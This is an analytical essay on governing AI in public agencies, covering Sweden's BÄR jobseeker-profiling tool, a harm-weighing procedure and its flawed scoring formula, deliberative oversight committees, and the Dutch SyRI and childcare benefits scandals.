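De Fine Licht still thinks there could be compelling reasons to keep the less accurate neural network. Neural networks have outperformed linear models elsewhere, and the government has directed agencies to adopt AI. Linear models and simple decision trees may not strictly count as AI.

Neither reason is persuasive. The success of neural networks elsewhere is a reason to keep testing them, but in the meantime BÄR should sort jobseekers with the model that works best for them. The directive de Fine Licht cites is a 2021 government commission whose title refers to promoting the public administration's *ability* to use AI, which is hard to read as an instruction to prefer a worse forecast. The decision that led to BÄR required only a statistical tool, and a linear model is one. He also counts "classic rule-based AI" among the technologies that participants in his deliberations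 should learn about, so a decision tree with six linear models would seem to qualify as AI.

A clear government order would be different because it would carry democratic authority, but it still couldn't excuse an agency from a statutory duty to give reasons.

### Conflicts that survive

Fairness is a better candidate for deliberation. When groups find work at different rates, an imperfect forecast cannot satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once. Suppose that 60 out of 100 jobseekers in one town will find work within six months, and 30 out of 100 in another. In both towns, the tool labels two thirds of those who will find work "near" the job market, and 80 percent of those it labels "near" do find work. But it also gives that label to 10 of the 40 people in the first town who will not find work (25 percent), and to 5 of the 70 in the second (7 percent). These people need help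 and are wrongly turned away.

A better formula cannot remove this problem while the forecasts remain imperfect. Arbetsförmedlingen checked that its new model's forecasts were calibrated within different groups, so that a given estimate means roughly the same for each group. That is a reasonable definition of fairness, but a jobseeker who has wrongly lost a place might reasonably prefer another.

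De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, give a hypothetical example in which a city has to allocate scarce public housing. It has four options:

- a highly accurate deep-learning model that uses administrative records and social media data
- an interpretable model that uses only administrative data people have consented to share, and is slightly less accurate but treats groups more equally
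- a points system with perfect parity between groups and the lowest accuracy of the three
- the existing queue, which is first come, first served

Dominance rules out the queue, which does worse on both accuracy and parity. The deep model is ruled out because it uses data without consent. The interpretable model is more accurate and the points system is more equal, so both remain. The city could toss a coin between them, but this would give the families who lose out no reason for the result.

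The eliminations depend partly on which values and rules the city accepts. A queue needs hardly any personal data, so it is not dominated if privacy counts as a separate value. The deep model fails because the city has accepted a rule against using data without consent. That rule is a moral or legal commitment that can be applied within supervaluationism but not derived from it.

The same kind of rule matters for BÄR. De Fine Licht says that Swedish agencies must justify individual decisions by clear reference to the applicable rules. If the network made that impossible, the agency could not lawfully use it, however accurate it was. This conflicts with his treatment of efficiency and legality as aims the agency could trade against each other. If the agency could give legally sufficient reasons while using the network, it would still have to decide how much value to place on explaining decisions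 better than the law requires, and only that question is suitable for a vote.

### Deliberating on what remains

Following the philosophers Herlitz and Sadek, de Fine Licht wants people to exchange reasons and then vote. He appeals to John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a result is just because a fair procedure produced it. The procedure therefore has to be very good, and he sets six conditions for it. The right-hand column gives examples of how they would apply to the employment service.

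| Condition | What it requires | For the employment service |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see the decision and the reasons for it | Published agendas, minutes and annual reports |
| Relevance | Arguments rest on evidence and on principles that everyone has reason to accept | Appeals to values such as democracy and legality, not just to cost |
| Inclusion | Everyone affected can take part, including marginalised groups | Seats for jobseekers, caseworkers, unions and employers |
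| Fair cooperation | Participants respect each other, and those with less experience get support | Teaching about what AI can and cannot do |
| Appeal and revision | People can challenge decisions, and new evidence can change them | Appeals go to someone other than the original decision-maker |
| Enforcement | An oversight body makes sure that the other conditions are met | External audits |

An AI governance committee would do most of this work. It would hold public hearings, decide how to balance accuracy between demographic groups, and say when a caseworker must review a recommendation more closely. Department heads would turn its principles into guidelines, and caseworkers would report back on how the guidelines worked. The committee would also publish its minutes, which is in tension with de Fine Licht's 2020 argument that officials deliberate worse in front of an audience.

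The committee is a proposal. De Fine Licht states that the agency had none of these mechanisms when it launched BÄR, but a summary table in the paper uses the past tense, with entries such as "Established an AI Governance Committee" and "Created an appeal system". Someone who read only the table would think the agency had already tried the procedure.

A modest real example of inclusion comes from Germany, where Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed caseworkers while designing a prototype tool for matching jobseekers with jobs (*Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*). The researchers gave caseworkers no vote, but they did consult them before the important design choices were final.

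Involving jobseekers can also improve the forecasts. *Predicting re-employment* (2023) compared machine-learning forecasts with the expectations of unemployed people and their caseworkers. The jobseekers' assessments sometimes contained information that the algorithm had missed, as did the caseworkers' to a lesser extent. This is a reason to ask jobseekers about their prospects and to let caseworkers depart from the recommendation. However, jobseekers might understate their prospects if they knew that a pessimistic forecast would get them more help.

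### Who authorises the committee?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, set simpler conditions. An agency must keep clear and just lines of human accountability, and the people who work with a system must be able to verify that it functions correctly. The agency should introduce AI only where this does not damage its legitimacy or its stewardship, by which they mean its capacity to provide long-term stability.

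They are less worried about opacity than de Fine Licht is. If a system marks where two documents disagree, an official can check the result by reading them, without knowing how the software works. But a caseworker can't check a BÄR forecast this way. As Helgesson points out, nobody can observe a person's chance of getting a job, only whether she gets one. Analysts can compare forecasts with results across thousands of people, but that doesn't let the caseworker who signs the letter check the forecast for one person. If the agency also tells her to follow the recommendation, she risks being blamed for something she could neither check nor control.

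The committee also has trouble meeting the demand for lines of accountability. Schmitz and Bryson hold that officials act legitimately when their accountability can be traced to people who answer to the public. In Sweden, parliament makes the law, the government instructs the agency, and the agency's management answers for how it carries out those instructions. De Fine Licht has the management set up the committee. He says decisions at this level typically involve elected officials, but his list of members includes none. Jobseekers' representatives and union officials may know a great deal about how BÄR affects people, but voters did not choose them and cannot remove them.

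Fair deliberation alone does not solve this. Suppose the committee votes for a definition of fairness that moves places in the programme from one group to another, against the government's stated priorities. If the vote is binding, an unelected body has changed public policy. If it is only advisory, the head of the agency can accept or reject it and remains accountable for the choice, but the jobseekers have less power than they might expect from a vote. Parliament could pass a statute that gives the committee limited binding powers and sets out who appoints its members. Without such a statute, an agency would do better to treat the committee's conclusions as advice, publish them, and explain publicly whenever it departs from them.

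## Weighing harm and deciding whether to deploy

An agency may compare all the systems on offer and still do better to use none of them. De Fine Licht and Folland wrote their 2025 paper partly for this decision. Anna Folland, a philosopher at Roskilde University in Denmark, works on what harm is and why it matters morally. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Measure how the system would harm and benefit people.
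2. Weigh the harms against the benefits.
3. Check the system against trustworthy-AI criteria.
4. Resolve conflicts by eliminating options that are clearly worse.
5. Have the people concerned deliberate on whatever conflicts remain.

Steps 4 and 5 use the elimination rules and conditions of fair procedure that de Fine Licht had already applied to BÄR. The weighing of harm is new, as are the thresholds that a system must meet before an agency may deploy it.

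### What counts as harm

An event harms someone if it lowers her well-being, and benefits her if it raises it. On the counterfactual account, an event harms her if she would have been better off had it not happened. On the causal account, it harms her if it causes something bad for her, such as the loss of her home, and no comparison is needed.

The counterfactual and causal accounts disagree about harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose a system stops a woman's housing benefit, but a caseworker would otherwise have stopped it on the same day. The system has harmed her on the causal account but not on the counterfactual one. De Fine Licht and Folland do not choose between the accounts, but they give such "redundant" harms less weight rather than none, which fits the causal account better.

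They suggest measuring well-being with three standard questionnaires, which cover people's moods, satisfaction with life, and sense of purpose and growth. The agency would use them before and after introducing the system, and compare the changes across demographic groups. But an agency that is still deciding has no "after" scores, so it needs a pilot or an estimate. Averages can also hide the worst harms. If a system ruins 50 families out of 100,000 and their satisfaction scores each fall by 20 points, the average falls by 0.01 points.

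### When a benefit is worth a harm

There is always some moral reason not to harm people, and it is stronger when the harm is severe and avoidable. Following the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, de Fine Licht and Folland accept that harm can be permissible if the person deserves it or consents to it, or if it prevents a greater harm. A parent whom an agency wrongly accuses of fraud neither deserves the accusation nor consents to it, so the agency would have to show that its system prevents a greater harm.

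They also hold that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equally large benefit, so their scoring divides benefits by 1.5. They report adjusting this number until it gave consistent results across established philosophical examples, and they advise agencies to refine it. The choice of divisor can easily change the outcome. A benefit of 80 is worth about 53 after division by 1.5, so it doesn't justify a harm of 60. If the agency divided by 1.25, the benefit would be worth 64 and would justify the harm.

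How a benefits agency weighs harm also depends on what it counts as harming people and what it counts as failing to benefit them. Wrongly stopping a family's payments is plainly a harm. If the agency wrongly refuses the same payments to a family that is newly applying, an official could say that it merely failed to benefit them, and give their loss less weight. But both families are missing money they had a right to, so the agency should count both as harmed.

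### A scoring formula with its scales reversed

The paper's appendix has a formula for the weight of a harm:

severity × (6 − inevitability) × (6 − redundancy)

Each factor gets a score from 1 to 5. The formula for a benefit is the same, with the result divided by 1.5. The appendix gives scores for two examples but does not work them out:

| | Severity | Inevitability | Redundancy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
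| Harm A | 4 (high) | 2 (mostly avoidable) | 1 (unique to AI) | 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 |
| Benefit B | 3 (moderate) | 4 (likely regardless) | 3 (partially redundant) | 3 × 2 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 12 |

These results make sense. Harm A is severe, avoidable and due to the system, so it should count for a lot.

However, the written scoring key reverses two of the scales. An inevitability of 5 means "fully avoidable", and a redundancy of 5 means that the impact is unique to the system. With those meanings, the worst possible harm that the agency could have avoided scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while an equally severe harm that nobody could have avoided, and that would have happened anyway, scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

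The paper's illustration has this problem. For the Dutch fraud-detection cases, de Fine Licht and Folland suggest a severity of 5, an inevitability of 4 and a "nonredundancy" of 5, and conclude that the ethical concern is high. But the formula gives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10, out of a possible 125. An official who took "nonredundancy" to mean that the last subtraction had already been done would get 5 × 2 × 5 = 50.

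The agency can fix this by keeping the formula and reversing the key, so that 5 means "certain to occur" and "would happen anyway". It can also keep the key and multiply the three scores without subtracting anything. Either way, the Dutch harm scores 100 and Harm A still scores 80.

The formula would still have other faults after this repair. Inevitability and redundancy both concern whether the harm would have happened without the system, so the formula comes close to counting one consideration twice. It also omits probability and the number of people affected, so a system that wrongly evicts one family gets the same score as one that wrongly evicts ten thousand. De Fine Licht and Folland discuss how often harms occur and who bears them, but an agency that relied on the score would miss both.

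### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

De Fine Licht and Folland discuss two Dutch cases together, although they involved different systems and went wrong in different ways.

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a legal instrument that let the government link data from several agencies to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Civil society groups and two private individuals sued the state. On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that preventing fraud served the country's economic welfare, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that interest and the intrusion into private life, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent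 and verifiable". The legislation therefore had no binding effect.

The Hague District Court's ruling was about the law and gives no count of people whom SyRI wrongly accused. The childcare benefits scandal is mainly about harm to families. Narayanan (2025) describes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* how the authorities accused parents of fraud, often on the basis of flawed data and without an opportunity to appeal. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026), a letter to the Dutch senate, the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) says the state caused "unprecedented injustice" to parents, children, former partners and surviving relatives.

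More than 69,000 parents applied for redress, and the authorities had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025. Not every applicant was a victim, but those the authorities recognised as victims received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. Some are still claiming compensation for further losses.

The scoring formula suits neither case well. SyRI intruded slightly on the privacy of very many people. If an official gave that intrusion a severity of 2, the score could not exceed 50 even under the repaired formula, however many people's data the government linked. In the childcare case the repaired score is high, but de Fine Licht and Folland chose the numbers in hindsight. Officials introducing such a system would have been thinking about catching fraud and might have given false accusations a severity of 2.

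The check in step 3 depends less on foresight. Before a system has harmed anyone, officials can find out whether parents have a working appeal and whether anyone outside the agency can verify how the system selects people. The SyRI judgment also shows that steps 2 and 3 are hard to separate. The judges treated transparency as part of the balance itself, not as a separate item, since a state can hardly justify an intrusion that nobody can check.

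In step 4, de Fine Licht and Folland exclude the original designs by dominance because, they say, targeted audits or screening with a human in the loop did at least as well without discriminating. They give no figures for this. The human in the loop may also change little. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, a book on automated government in Sweden and elsewhere, argue that employees often find it difficult or impossible to reject a system's proposed decision.

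De Fine Licht and Folland say that the Dutch example shows how to apply their procedure but "does not validate" it. They propose validating it through pilot studies in agencies, simulations, comparisons between cases, and tests of whether different assessors give the same scores. Even a small pilot would probably have exposed the reversed scales.

### No deployment below the threshold

In step 3 the agency rates the system on each criterion as fully compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. A note in the appendix then sets the thresholds:

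- The agency may not deploy a system that is noncompliant on any criterion.
- Legality, fairness and the possibility of appeal require full compliance.
- Every other criterion requires at least partial compliance, with a plan and a deadline for improving it.

Two tables later, an example of a final decision appears to break the first rule by approving an option that the thresholds would stop. That option has moderate harms and high benefits. It fully meets six of the ten criteria, partially meets three, and fails one, and the verdict is "implement with modifications". An alternative with low harms and low benefits fails none of the criteria, but its verdict is "reject" because its benefits are too small and too few stakeholders took part.

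On a charitable reading, the agency must make the modifications first and may deploy the system only once it no longer fails any part of the assessment. The table's justification, that modifications can address the weaknesses, fits this reading but doesn't specify when the modifications must happen. An agency in a hurry would take it to mean that it can deploy the system first and modify it later. The table should specify that approval takes effect only after a new assessment.

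The thresholds also seem to conflict with the paper de Fine Licht published five months earlier, in May 2025. There he described AI governance as a balancing act, rejected "a rigid pass/fail evaluation", and did not assume that a system must meet every condition at once. But he also told agencies to record which values are "not subject to compromise", and he treated public justification and appeal in high-stakes cases as conditions that do not reduce to anything more basic.

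The two papers are compatible if the thresholds are minimum standards and balancing happens above them. An agency could then trade some accuracy for a better explanation, but it could not trade away the right to appeal. How strict this is depends on where noncompliance begins. If a model as hard to explain as BÄR's neural network counts as noncompliant on explainability, the threshold excludes it. The long argument about whether two points of accuracy could justify the model is needed only if it counts as partially compliant.

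Fairness is harder to handle because, as with the two towns of jobseekers, the agency has to choose a definition, and "full compliance" can only mean compliance with that definition. De Fine Licht and Folland refer to disparity thresholds specified in advance, but they leave such choices to deliberation, which comes two steps later. At least that part of the deliberation therefore has to happen before this step.

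### Refusing a use in advance

De Fine Licht and Folland assess one system at a time, while some critics think there should be a presumption against certain uses of AI. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) apply this presumption to systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. This category excludes traffic forecasts and programs that apply fixed eligibility rules for a benefit.

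They collected 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and looked for seven flaws in each:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The thing predicted may be a poor stand-in for what matters, as when a health programme predicts costs instead of needs.
- The training data may not match the people the system is used on.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
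- The system may perform worse for some groups, and technical changes can't fix this.
- Proper appeals use up the savings from automation.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found full or partial evidence of every flaw in every system, so they call such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and want developers and agencies to have to show otherwise. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they put the thesis differently and say that these systems fail on their own terms.

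BÄR fits the definition closely, and the first flaw on the list is a problem for it. Suppose two jobseekers each have a 40 percent chance of finding work without the programme. With it, one would have a 45 percent chance and the other 60 percent. The second has four times as much to gain, but a tool that forecasts their chances without the programme treats them alike, even if its forecasts are perfectly accurate.

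The evidence for a presumption against the whole class is weaker. Wang and colleagues picked especially consequential systems and drew their objections from past controversies, so it isn't surprising that the objections fit. Some of the partial evidence comes from similar systems or from their own analysis. They also don't propose a complete ban. A government that imposes a burden on people who cannot go elsewhere needs a lot of justification, while a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs little. They add that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms.

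This brings them closer to de Fine Licht and Folland than the word "illegitimate" suggests, since both would stop a system that an agency cannot justify. The two positions differ most when evidence is missing. An agency that doesn't know how many people its system would wrongly accuse can enter a low number in step 2 and carry on, but it would have to stop under a presumption. De Fine Licht and Folland do count missing error rates against the Dutch systems in step 3, and they could apply the same rule to the harms.

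Weighing harms can rule out a whole class of uses. Narayanan, one of the four critics, welcomes some cost–benefit analysis and cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson on jailing people before trial. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various amounts of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is a grave harm, which only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify, and that no existing risk tool can identify people that dangerous. This result is stronger than a severity score from officials because it rests on what people said they would accept for themselves.

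In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues on grounds of rights that some systems may be incompatible with the state's duty to keep its decisions transparent and open to challenge. He thinks the state should prohibit any such system, whatever it saves. He sorts public tasks by how much they vary from case to case and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. Checking benefit claims for fraud can be routine, but errors in it do serious damage, so a task can be easy to automate without being safe to automate.

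When the state allows a system, de Fine Licht wants the approval to cover only a specified use, so that an agency needs new authorisation before it turns a planning tool into a fraud detector. Where the risk to human rights is high, the approval would also expire, and the agency would have to justify the system again with a record of the people it had harmed.
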